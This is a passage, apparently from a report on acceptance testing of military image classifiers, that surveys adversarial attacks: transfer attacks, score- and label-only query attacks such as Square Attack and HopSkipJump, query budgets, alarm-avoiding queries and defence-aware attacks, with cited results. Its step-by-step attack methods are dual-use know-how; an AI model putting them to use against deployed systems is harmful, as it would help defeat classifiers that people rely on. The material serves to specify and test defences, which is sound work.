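Despite the low figure, the defended models may still be vulnerable to an attacker who has their parameters. Wang and colleagues compared white-box and transfer attacks on four adversarially trained classifiers. All the figures below are for PGD at 4/255, and the transfer attacks come from the other three defended models.

| Defended target | White-box success rate | Highest transfer success rate |
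|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 14.2% | 2.2% |
| ViT-B | 42.0% | 13.6% |
| Swin-B | 32.4% | 5.4% |

Three of the four models would fail the 20 percent threshold against the white-box attacker but pass it against all the transfer attackers. ConvNeXt-B would pass in both cases. If a contract doesn't specify whether the attacker has the model's parameters, whoever designs the test decides whether the other three are accepted.

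Djilani and colleagues found even wider gaps with undefended surrogates. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that testers run with full access to the model, succeeded 43.8 percent of the time on a defended ResNet-50. The nine transfer methods succeeded 1.0 to 2.9 percent of the time. On Swin-L, a much larger defended model, AutoAttack succeeded 26.0 percent of the time and the transfer methods succeeded about 1 percent of the time or less.

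### The choice of surrogate

A low transfer rate may only reflect a poorly chosen surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, PGD examples from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled the defended ResNet-50 0.4 percent of the time, despite the identical architecture. Examples from a defended ViT-B fooled it 7.4 percent of the time. On Swin-L, Djilani and colleagues raised one method's success rate from 0.5 to 8.2 percent by replacing an undefended surrogate with a defended one. They attribute the increase to defended models having more similar gradients, which they measured with cosine similarity (1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated). Defended targets matched defended surrogates more closely than they matched undefended surrogates, even across very different architectures.

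On CIFAR-10, the best attack from a defended surrogate lowered the accuracy of defended targets by 17 points, compared with 4.6 points for the best attack from an undefended one. The 17-point drop converts to a success rate of 19.6 percent, just inside the contract's limit. A contractor who tested only with undefended surrogates would report a result well within that limit.

Whether the target has a defence is therefore another item of attacker knowledge, but keeping it secret seems to gain the defender little. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to compare a defender who reveals this with one who conceals it, assuming both sides choose their models as well as they can. Revealing it raised the target's error rate by at most 1.04 percentage points for any attack on either of two image datasets. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended can use a defended surrogate most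 of the time, and a tester who plays an uninformed attacker should do the same.

Some defences offer little protection once the attacker has a suitable surrogate. A purifier cleans a picture before it reaches the classifier, for example by blurring it, compressing it or redrawing it with an image-generating model. Wang and colleagues placed eight purifiers in turn in front of an otherwise undefended ResNet-50. Attacks that ignored the purifier succeeded 5 to 33 percent of the time. When the researchers prepared attacks through a surrogate, a ninth purifier that redraws the picture in just three steps, the attacks succeeded against the other eight 58 to 96 percent of the time.

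In that test the attacker had the classifier's parameters but not the purifier's, so the attack was white-box only for the classifier. If a military system combines a public classifier with a secret filter, the buyer has to state the attacker's knowledge of each part separately.

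## Access and query limits: attacks that see only a model's outputs

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target and see its answers does not need a surrogate. The attacker can alter a picture, see how the answer changes and use that to choose the next alteration. How fast this works depends on what the target returns. With score access, the attacker sees a confidence score for every label, such as 0.90 for "tank" and 0.06 for "bus". With label access, the attacker sees only the winning label, "tank".

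### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker with score access can measure the gradient instead of computing it from the parameters. The attacker submits a picture, raises one pixel value slightly, submits the picture again and compares the two scores. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, restate the formula behind ZOO, an early attack of this kind:

ĝⱼ = (L(x + δeⱼ, y) − L(x, y)) / δ

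Here L is the loss, which the attacker works out from the returned scores, and x and y are again the picture and its correct label. The term x + δeⱼ is the picture with only its jth value raised by a small amount δ, and ĝⱼ is the estimated gradient for that value, called a finite difference.

Suppose the score for "tank" is 0.90 and the loss is the negative logarithm of that score, or 0.1054. The attacker raises one pixel value by 0.01 and the score falls to 0.899, which gives a loss of 0.1065. The estimated slope of the loss is 0.0011/0.01, or about 0.11, which is positive, so the attacker should brighten that pixel. If the target rounded its scores to whole percentages, both scores would be 90 percent and the attacker would learn nothing from changing this pixel.

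Once the attacker has estimated the gradient for every pixel value, the attack can continue like the fast gradient sign method, but the estimate takes many queries. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, contains 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 150,529 queries. Later methods need far fewer because they test patterns that cover many pixels at once, or reuse information from earlier steps. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) includes one of these methods, Bandits, in a comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. With ε at 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries per picture, Bandits fooled a ResNet-50 98.6 percent of the time, and its successful attacks took 727 queries on average.

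### Random search: Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues' own method does not estimate a gradient. It makes random changes and keeps the ones that help:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full ε, and query the target.
2. Pick a square at a random position. Within it, shift each colour channel up or down by the full ε, again at random.
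3. Query the target, and compare its score for the correct label with its highest score for any other label.
4. Keep the square if the gap between the two scores has shrunk. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat with smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The first squares cover 5 percent of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels if the picture is 224 by 224. The attack then shrinks them on a fixed schedule, which the researchers scale to the number of queries allowed. A tester who wants the success rate at 1,000 queries should therefore run the attack with a cap of 1,000, because stopping a 10,000-query attack at 1,000 gives the result of an attacker who planned for a longer search.

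In the 2019 experiments, with the same ε and cap as for Bandits, Square Attack fooled the ResNet-50 on every picture, using an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the pictures.

The attack still works well. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran it against ViT-B/16, a transformer, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with the same ε and cap. It succeeded on 99.9 percent of them with a median of 102 queries. Their own attack, RIBA, trains a small model as it runs to predict which changes will work. It succeeded on every picture with a median of 79 queries.

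### Following the boundary: HopSkipJump

Neither method works if the target returns only labels, because there is no score to compare. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start instead from a picture that the target already gets wrong and move it towards the original:

1. Mix random noise into the original picture until the label changes.
2. Query the picture halfway between this one and the original. Keep halving the interval to find the decision boundary, the point at which the label flips. Ten queries narrow it down to about a thousandth of the distance.
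3. At the boundary, query a batch of tiny random variations and note which ones the target gets wrong.
4. Average the variations, counting those that fooled the target as positive and the rest as negative. The result approximates the direction of the gradient.
5. Take a step in that direction, halving the step if the target labels the new picture correctly.
6. Return to step 2 from the new picture, which usually leads to a boundary point closer to the original.

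Step 4 is the label-only counterpart of the finite difference. With B variations u₁ to u_B, each of size δ, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where φ is +1 if the target gets the picture wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The first batch has 100 variations and later ones are larger.

An attacker who sees only labels needs more queries than one who sees scores, because most small changes to an input don't change the label. If a change lowers the score for "tank" from 0.90 to 0.899, an attacker who sees the score can tell that the change helped, but the label is still "tank". *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, a 2025 paper on label-only attacks, explains that the label usually changes only near the decision boundary, so the attacker has to find that boundary and search along it. Even there, each query shows only whether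 the label changed, whereas a score also shows how much the change helped.

In the original papers, Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, fooled a ResNet-50 on at least half of the ImageNet pictures within 11 queries at an ε of 0.05. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, still had a median distance from the original of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, so it had succeeded on fewer than half at the same ε. The two teams used different test pictures, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

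Newer label-only attacks have closed much of the gap with attacks that see the model's scores. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which starts from a pattern based on the picture's own textures. This pattern tends to lie much closer to the decision boundary than random noise does. On ImageNet, with ε at 0.05 and a cap of 5,000 queries, DPAttack fooled a ResNet-50 on all 200 test pictures with a median of 39 queries. Hiding the scores therefore slows an attack, but a contractor should not expect that alone to stop it.

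### How the query cap decides the result

HopSkipJump's original results show how much the query limit matters. Chen and colleagues measured a median distance on ImageNet of 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. At an ε of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack had therefore succeeded on fewer than half of the images after 1,000 queries and on more than half after 5,000.

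Liu and colleagues give a fuller curve for a recent model, a large version of CLIP, which matches pictures to text descriptions. They attacked it on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual settings. The attacker saw only labels, and ε was 0.05. RayS, an older attack from 2020, reverses the changes in smaller and smaller blocks of the picture and keeps the reversals that bring the boundary closer.

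| Query cap per picture | RayS success rate | DPAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 13.0% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.0% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 73.0% | 88.5% |
| 6,000 | 82.0% | 92.5% |
| 15,000 | 91.5% | 98.0% |

Against RayS, this model stays within the 20 percent limit when the attacker is capped at 100 queries, but exceeds it when the cap is 500. Only the cap changed, and with 200 test pictures the difference is too large to be chance. If a contract sets a maximum success rate for an attacker with query access but doesn't set a query cap, whoever chooses the cap can determine whether the model passes.

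A query cap alone is not enough, since at 100 queries the model passes against RayS and fails badly against DPAttack. The buyer should leave testers free to use attacks newer than the contract. Testers also need to check that an attack is working properly, because one that performs far below its published results on a familiar model will make any system look robust. In Liu and colleagues' test on the ResNet-50, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21 percent of pictures with 5,000 queries at an ε of 0.05. In the original paper, it had succeeded on more than half with the same number of queries at about a third of that ε.

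Published query caps vary widely. Krone and colleagues call 10,000 queries common practice, and Chen and colleagues allowed up to 25,000. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, a 2026 paper on a defence, allows only 1,000 on ImageNet at an ε of 0.05. A contractor who cites a low attack success rate from a test like that has not shown how the defence would hold up against ten times as many queries.

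The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on the goal. Making a classifier give a vehicle any wrong label is easier than making it call the vehicle a bus. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was still 0.091 for a chosen wrong label, compared with 0.007 for any wrong label. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for a score-based attack that paints thin digital rectangles over roughly 1 percent of an ImageNet picture. This attack has no ε because the painted pixels can take any colour. Against ViT-B/16, doubling the cap from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised the success rate only from 95.2 to 95.8 percent for any wrong label, but from 43.2 to 69.6 percent for a randomly chosen one.

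Queries can also remove the advantage that defended models had against transfer attacks. Krone and colleagues attacked one of the most robust public CIFAR-10 models, which was trained on adversarial examples, with ε at 8/255 and a cap of 10,000 queries. RIBA used only the model's scores and succeeded on 18 percent of 100 pictures. PGD used the model's parameters and up to 10,000 steps, and also succeeded on 18 percent. The sample is too small to prove that the two attacks are equally strong, or that the model would pass the 20 percent line on a larger test. But a buyer should not assume that secret parameters will protect a defended model from an enemy who can query it thousands of times.

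### What an average query count leaves out

Many papers summarise an attack by the average number of queries it needs, and usually count only the attacks that succeeded. This can make a poor attack look efficient, because the average leaves out the harder pictures on which it failed. In Liu and colleagues' ResNet-50 test, with a cap of 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump averaged 210 queries but succeeded on only 21 percent of the pictures, while RayS averaged 522 and succeeded on all of them.

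Counting each failure as the full 5,000 queries reverses the order. HopSkipJump's average becomes

0.21 × 210 + 0.79 × 5,000 = 3,994

and RayS stays at 522. Gupta and colleagues use this convention for STROKE. It is fairer, but the average then depends heavily on the cap, so the cap has to appear beside it.

Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the problem differently, by comparing attacks only on images on which all of them succeeded. They tested Square Attack under the L2 norm on an Inception v3 network, using ImageNet images, an ε of 5 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries per success and a rival attack, SimBA, averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5 percent of the images and Square Attack on 7.1 percent. On the images on which every attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

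The same mistake could mislead a buyer who compares defences. Suppose a defence stops every attack that would need more than 100 queries but no others. The average number of queries per successful attack would fall, as though the defence had made attacks easier. A contract should therefore cap the attack success rate at a stated number of queries and not use averages to decide whether a system passes.

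### White-box and black-box attacks on cybersecurity classifiers

A system's type can also determine which query attacks work. In July 2026 Rajhans and Khawarev compared five attacks on classifiers that detect phishing sites and malicious network traffic. These classifiers take measurements as input, such as the length of a web address, not images. The researchers tested a neural network and two models built from decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. An attacker could shift each measurement by up to 0.30 standard deviations.

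The table gives the results for the phishing data. Each figure under an attack is the model's accuracy averaged over values of ε from 0 to 0.30, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Model | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 85.7% | 61.0% | 72.5% | not run | not run | not run |
| Random forest | 97.7% | not run | not run | 91.5% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
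| XGBoost | 98.1% | not run | not run | 98.0% | 36.2% | 65.3% |

ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost, though it made 980 queries per case at each ε and Square Attack made only 150. XGBoost uses decision trees, which compare each measurement with fixed cut-offs, so its score stays exactly the same until a measurement crosses one. ZOO's tiny changes rarely cross a cut-off, so the finite difference is usually zero. Square Attack makes full-sized changes that cross many of them. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not improve its result on XGBoost. Even with a larger query budget, a tester who used only ZOO would have passed a model that Square Attack defeats easily.

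The figures do not show whether white-box attacks are stronger than black-box ones, because no model was tested against both. Another problem is that PGD, a white-box attack, did worse than the single-step method it refines. Rajhans and Khawarev traced this to a step size that was too small, and PGD outperformed the single-step method when they increased it.

They left the query attacks off the neural network because white-box attacks are, in their view, strictly stronger when gradients are available. An attacker who knows the parameters can always use queries too, but a particular white-box attack can be weaker than a query attack. This can happen when a defence distorts the gradient without removing the weakness, an effect known as gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues found an example in a network for handwritten digits trained to resist L∞ changes. Under the L2 norm, with ε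 at 2.0, its robust accuracy was 59.8 percent against PGD with 100 restarts, but 16.7 percent against Square Attack with 10,000 queries. Acceptance tests against a white-box attacker should therefore include query attacks.

### Queries that raise an alarm

A single cap treats all queries alike, but some carry more risk for the attacker. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, consider systems that look for something bad, such as malware or forbidden images. If an attacker submits a picture and the system recognises it, the system may block the account or alert a person. They call this a flagged query and write the attacker's cost as

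cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number that the system flags, c₀ the small cost of any query and c_flagged the much larger extra cost of a flagged one.

Attacks that search near the decision boundary raise many alarms because a large share of their queries land on the side that gets flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues counted the queries that label-only attacks on a ResNet-50 needed to bring the median L∞ distance down to 8/255 on ImageNet. They treated a query as flagged when the model gave it the image's original label, and allowed at most 1,000 flagged queries per image in their main tests.

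| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

If a flagged query is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary one, flagged queries make up nearly all of the attacker's total in both rows. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 critique of research on evasion, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert defenders. By that standard, RayS's 328 queries would be too many against a monitored system, even though they are far below a cap of 10,000.

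The buyer can cap both total queries and flagged queries, for example at 10,000 and 100. If only flagged queries were capped, attackers could reduce them by making many more unflagged ones. When Debenedetti and colleagues changed the HopSkipJump attack to avoid alarms under the L2 norm, flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but unflagged ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. *Rewriting the Budget*, a 2025 follow-up, criticises such attacks for making millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that researchers report both counts, and a contract can require testers to do the same.

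The lower cap is justified only if the fielded system logs its alarms and somebody acts on them. A cap on flagged queries also limits an enemy who wants to hide a tank much more than one who wants a bus reported as a tank. Every failed attempt to hide the tank raises an alarm, because the system reports a tank. Failed attempts with the bus look like ordinary traffic, so the system may raise no alarm until the attack succeeds.

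### From a rate limit to a query budget

Operators of online services usually limit how fast a customer can send queries, not how many they can send in all. To turn a rate into a query budget, the buyer has to add a duration:

queries = rate × time

A rate limit hardly constrains a patient attacker unless the operator also limits the total number of queries. One query a second adds up to 86,400 in a day, and even one a minute passes 10,000 in a week. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, enough to make 10,000 queries in under six minutes.

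The result also depends on whether the cap applies to each picture or to the whole attack. Research papers almost always set it per picture. A day's 86,400 queries cover only eight pictures at 10,000 queries each, but more than 1,100 at 73 each, the average Square Attack needed against the ResNet-50. An enemy who needs to hide one vehicle can use all the queries on it, so a per-picture cap suits that case. If the enemy must defeat the system on hundreds of pictures, the total matters more.

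The contract should also count pictures, not calls to the service. Krone and colleagues showed that RIBA can send several altered pictures in one call. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255 and a cap of 10,000, it averaged 107 calls with one picture per call, but needed 24 calls, containing 192 pictures, with eight per call. An attacker could therefore stay under a limit on calls while making more queries.

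### Online services and sensors in the field

Query attacks fit online services best, because the service returns an answer to every customer. Liu and colleagues tried DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services, using ImageNet pictures and an ε of 0.05. It succeeded every time on Google's and Imagga's services, 90 percent of the time on Baidu's and 75 percent on Tencent's. The successful attacks averaged about 20 queries, too few for an ordinary rate limit to stop them. If a military system runs as a service that many users can reach, the buyer should assume that an intruder with one stolen account could attack it this way.

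A drone's camera sends its results only to its own operator, so an enemy on the ground who puts a painted vehicle in front of it receives neither a score nor a label. At most, the enemy might see the drone turn towards the vehicle or fly on, and could not be sure the classifier was the reason. A query budget of zero is reasonable for this attacker, which leaves transfer attacks as the main digital threat.

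That budget applies only while the enemy has no copy of the model to query. Debenedetti and colleagues note that label-only attacks also suit someone with physical access to a model behind hardware protections, such as the one in a self-driving vehicle. If an enemy captures a drone and can read its labels, the defender can neither detect the queries nor cut them off. A drone that processes ten images a second could answer 864,000 queries in a day. The enemy could then use the resulting adversarial images against every other drone with the same model. The same danger arises if the contractor sells the classifier to civilian customers, who can query it as often as they like.

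A buyer of such a drone may therefore need the contract to set one maximum attack success rate for an enemy who cannot query the model and another for an enemy who has captured a unit. The number of queries the second enemy can make depends on the unit's processing speed and on how long the enemy could use it before the buyer replaces the model.

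## Perturbation size, computing effort and awareness of the defence

An enemy who captures a drone can query its image classifier a great many times. How often the classifier then fails depends on the number of queries, how much the attacker may alter each picture, how much computing goes into each one, and whether the attacker knows about any defence in front of the classifier. Researchers usually study these questions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet because other teams can repeat the tests.

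### What ε = 8/255 allows

An ordinary colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, ranging from 0 to 255. Researchers divide them by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. Under the L∞ norm, an attacker with an ε of 8/255 can raise or lower each original number by up to 8, or about 3 percent of the full range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

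The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, while the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes. In a grey picture with only four pixels, if the attacker changes each pixel by 8 levels, the L∞ distance is 8/255 and the L2 distance is √(4 × 8²)/255, or 16/255. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel, by 16 levels, both distances are 16/255. The two changes are equally large under L2, but the second is twice as large under L∞.

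A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The usual L2 budget for these images is only 0.5, which allows a change of 127 levels to one value or about 2 levels to each of the 3,072 values.

A model can resist one kind of input change and fail against another. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues tested 30 defended classifiers using several distances to measure the size of the changes, including L1, the sum of the absolute changes. The table shows the robust accuracy of two of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, both adversarially trained.

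| Distance and ε | Trained on L∞ attacks | Trained on L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 62.7% | 62.2% |
| L1, 12 | 7.8% | 51.7% |

A buyer who compared the two under L∞ would choose the first, and under L1 would choose the second by an even wider margin.

Specifying the distance measure and the budget still leaves an attacker some freedom in how to distribute the changes. An L1 budget of 12 allows an attacker to turn 12 values from black to white or to shift all 3,072 by a single level. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured how much an attack's success rate falls when large changes to single values are forbidden. On an undefended ResNet-50 with ImageNet pictures and an L1 budget of 20, one attack succeeded 89.0 percent of the time with no cap on the change to each value and 85.0 percent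 with a cap of 4/255. A filter that only removes conspicuous dots would therefore probably not stop such an attacker.

The cap has to apply during the attack's search. When Shirian and colleagues trimmed finished perturbations to fit the cap, the attack success rate was up to 88 percentage points lower than when the cap applied throughout the search. A contractor who trims attacks afterwards could therefore report an excellent result for a weak model. None of these distances suits a printed patch, whose limits must be stated in physical units.

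### The robustness-perturbation curve

A test at one ε shows only how many pictures survive changes of that size. Like Carlini and colleagues before them, Scionis and colleagues argue that testers should report the whole robustness-perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. For each picture x, an attack looks for the smallest change d(x) that makes the classifier get it wrong, with d(x) set to zero if the classifier is already wrong. The curve is then

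ρ(ε) = (number of test pictures with d(x) > ε) / (number of test pictures)

Suppose two classifiers label the same ten pictures correctly without an attack, and the tester finds these smallest changes.

| Classifier | Smallest successful changes, in units of 1/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 | 80% | 0% |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 7, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20 | 60% | 50% |

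At 8/255, A has an attack success rate of 20 percent and just meets the contract's limit, while B's rate is well above the limit. At 12/255, A fails on every picture and B on half of them. A test at 8/255 alone would not show how much worse A gets at 12/255.

The ranking of real models also changes with ε. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together with one trained only on L∞ attacks. Under the L2 norm, at the standard ε of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 58.9 percent and the second 70.3 percent. The curves cross at a larger ε, beyond which the first classifier has the higher robust accuracy. When the researchers ranked their 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten values of ε under L2, 17 moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

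Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the curve instead. They divide each model's area by that of a hypothetical model that matches the best real model's resistance on every picture. On this measure, the classifier that trailed at 0.5 scores slightly higher, at 60.4 percent against 59.5. But a buyer who expects an enemy to stay below 0.5 should prefer the other classifier, because the area also counts resistance to changes that this enemy would not make. The curve is more useful to a buyer than the area, and a contract could set a limit at two or three points on it.

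Dong (2020) had already drawn such curves in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* by running attacks repeatedly and narrowing down ε for each image. Benchmarks still tend to rank models at a single ε.

### Whether the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker may have all of a classifier's parameters and still not know that a purifier or another defence stands in front of it.

In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested their own defence against both kinds of attacker. DRIFT places four small filters in front of a classifier and picks one at random for each picture. Training makes the gradients through the filters point in different directions, so a change that works through one filter should often fail through another.

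The unaware attacker computes gradients for the bare classifier. The aware attacker knows the filters but can't predict which one the system will pick, so it averages the gradient over several random picks, a technique called expectation over transformation:

ĝ = (1/K) Σ ∇ₓ J(fₖ(x), y)

Here fₖ is the classifier together with the filter picked on the kth run, J is the loss and K is the number of runs. The table gives robust accuracy for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet under L∞ PGD attacks. Without an attack, the defended model labelled 80.5 percent of images correctly.

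| ε | Unaware attacker | Aware, K = 5 | Aware, K = 10 | Aware, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 74.7% | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 68.3% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |
| 20/255 | 58.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The defence seems to hold up well against the unaware attacker even at 20/255, a change large enough to be visible in many pictures. At 8/255, a robust accuracy of 68.3 percent converts to an attack success rate of about 15 percent, which meets the 20 percent limit. The aware attacker with 20 runs succeeds about 77 percent of the time with the same ε and classifier. These conversions are approximate because the paper's figures are not fully consistent. At 1/255 and five runs, the paper reports a robust accuracy of 82.0 percent, which is higher than the accuracy without an attack.

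A test with an unaware attacker can also lead a buyer to choose the worse defence. Guesmi and Shafique trained a simpler version of the filters without the steps that make the gradients diverge. Against the unaware attacker at 4/255, the simpler version had 76.1 percent accuracy and the full version had 74.7 percent. The aware attacker, with five runs, cut the simpler version's accuracy to 8.5 percent and the full version's to 56.7 percent.

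Awareness comes in degrees, as Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, show for defences that compress a picture and reconstruct it before classification. The hope is that compression discards the attacker's changes along with other fine detail. All their attackers had the parameters of the classifier, a ResNet-50, but they knew different amounts about the compression:

- **Unaware.** The attacker does not know that the system compresses pictures.
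- **Able to run the defence.** The attacker can put pictures through the compression and see the results, but cannot compute its gradients. In the most effective attack of this kind, the attacker trained a second network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradients instead.
- **Fully informed.** The attacker can compute gradients through the compression itself.

Räber and colleagues call these black-box, gray-box and white-box. The names could mislead a buyer, because even the black-box attacker has the classifier's gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet against a ten-step PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

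| Compression method | No attack | Unaware | Able to run the defence | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 56.8% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 26.6% | 23.9% |

JPEG is the ordinary image format, and the other three methods use neural networks. With JPEG, an attacker unaware of the defence succeeds about 14 percent of the time, so the system would meet the 20 percent limit. Being able to run the JPEG step is enough for an attacker to succeed on nearly every picture. JPEG software is on every computer, so the need to run this step gives the defender little protection.

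In the Hyperprior row, the attacker with the most information does worst because of gradient masking. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers, the attack did about as badly, so the real gradients had given it almost no help. A fully informed attacker would train the imitation network too, so the correct white-box result for Hyperprior is the lowest in its row, close to zero.

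CRDR held up best. Its "high realism" setting fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where compression has removed the original. Räber and colleagues argue that this realism makes the defence hard to attack, but the attack was still at an early stage after ten steps.

### Iterations, restarts and averaging

Each step, or iteration, of PGD needs at least one gradient. Räber and colleagues repeated the fully informed attack on CRDR with more steps, using 5,000 pictures. Accuracy without an attack was 62.0 percent.

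| PGD steps | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.1% | 36.1% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 23.3% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 37.1% | 20.8% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 36.7% | 19.9% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 36.9% | 19.2% | 6.5% | 1.3% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the ten-step test overstated robust accuracy almost fourfold. The high-realism setting still did better than the low-realism setting, which kept only 1.5 percent robust accuracy after 400 steps, but neither setting would be much use to an armed force facing this attacker.

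The number of steps at which the curve flattens depends on ε. At 2/255, results hardly changed after 100 steps. At 8/255, doubling the steps from 200 to 400 made the attack succeed on another 50 of the 5,000 pictures. A larger ε gives the attack more possible pictures to search, so a number of steps that is enough at one ε may be too few at a larger one. A contract could require Carlini and colleagues' doubling check at each ε, with the tester doubling the steps until the attack success rate rises by less than, say, half a percentage point.

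Averaging over random defences follows the same pattern. Against DRIFT at 1/255, going from 5 to 10 runs lowered robust accuracy by 4.8 points, and going from 10 to 20 lowered it by only 1.1. At 8/255 the falls were 12.7 and 6.3 points, so 20 runs were clearly too few. If each further doubling halved the fall, robust accuracy would settle at around 12 percent instead of the 18.5 percent found with 20 runs. With 40 steps and 20 runs, the attacker computes 800 gradients per picture, compared with 40 for the unaware attacker. Guesmi and Shafique's main results use only five runs.

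A restart begins the search from another random starting point within the same budget, and the tester counts a picture as defeated if any start succeeds. Restarts differ from attempts at the real goal because an attacker with a copy of the model can make them all in private and use only the picture that worked. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, lists a CIFAR-10 defence called k-Winners-Take-All, with ε at about 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 18.5 percent under AutoAttack, but fell to 7.4 percent under a longer test with one restart of a gradient attack and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

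The amount of computing needed also depends on the distance used to measure the perturbation. Scionis and colleagues compare budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. They call these passes queries, but their attacker has the model's parameters, so the number measures computing, not access to the target. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy under L∞ was 57.5 percent after 4,000 passes and 57.4 percent after 12,000. Under L1, the same model's robust accuracy fell from 7.0 to 4.4 percent.

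More searching can only lower a robustness curve, so a buyer can save money by running a short test first. A system that fails it would also fail a longer one. In an example from Scionis and colleagues, one model's L∞ curve after 4,000 passes lay entirely below a rival's curve after 12,000, so a buyer could reject it after a third of the passes. A system that passes the short test still needs the longer one.

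An attack can stop improving with more steps even when a different attack would lower accuracy much further. At 4/255, the fully informed attack left Hyperprior with 78.8 percent accuracy after 10 steps and 78.9 percent after 400. Under the doubling rule the test was complete, but the attack through the imitation network reduced accuracy to 1.0 percent. The doubling rule therefore needs to be paired with at least one attack of a different kind, preferably one that does not rely on the defence's own gradients.

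### The best public results

As of May 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had 93.68 percent accuracy without an attack and 73.71 percent robust accuracy under L∞ at an ε of 8/255. Its attack success rate is therefore 1 − 73.71/93.68, or 21.3 percent, and no model on that list would meet the contract's 20 percent limit at this ε. Under L2 at an ε of 0.5, the leading model had 95.54 percent clean accuracy and 84.97 percent robust accuracy, which gives an attack success rate of 11.1 percent, comfortably within the limit. Whether the best public models can meet the limit therefore depends on which of these two common budgets the contract specifies. Both results are for tiny images that are nothing like drone footage.

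The attacker's awareness of the defence affects results even among the leading models. MeanSparse, in second place, adds a processing step to the top-ranked model. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 75.28 percent, which would put it first, and the attack success rate was 19.6 percent. An attack adapted to the extra step lowered robust accuracy to 73.10 percent and raised the success rate to 21.9 percent. MeanSparse would therefore have passed the acceptance test under the standard attack but failed it under the adapted one.

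Another model's score fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when testers added a transfer attack prepared on the public model its developers had started from. A contractor who builds on a public model gives the enemy a similar surrogate, so the acceptance test should include attacks prepared on that public model.

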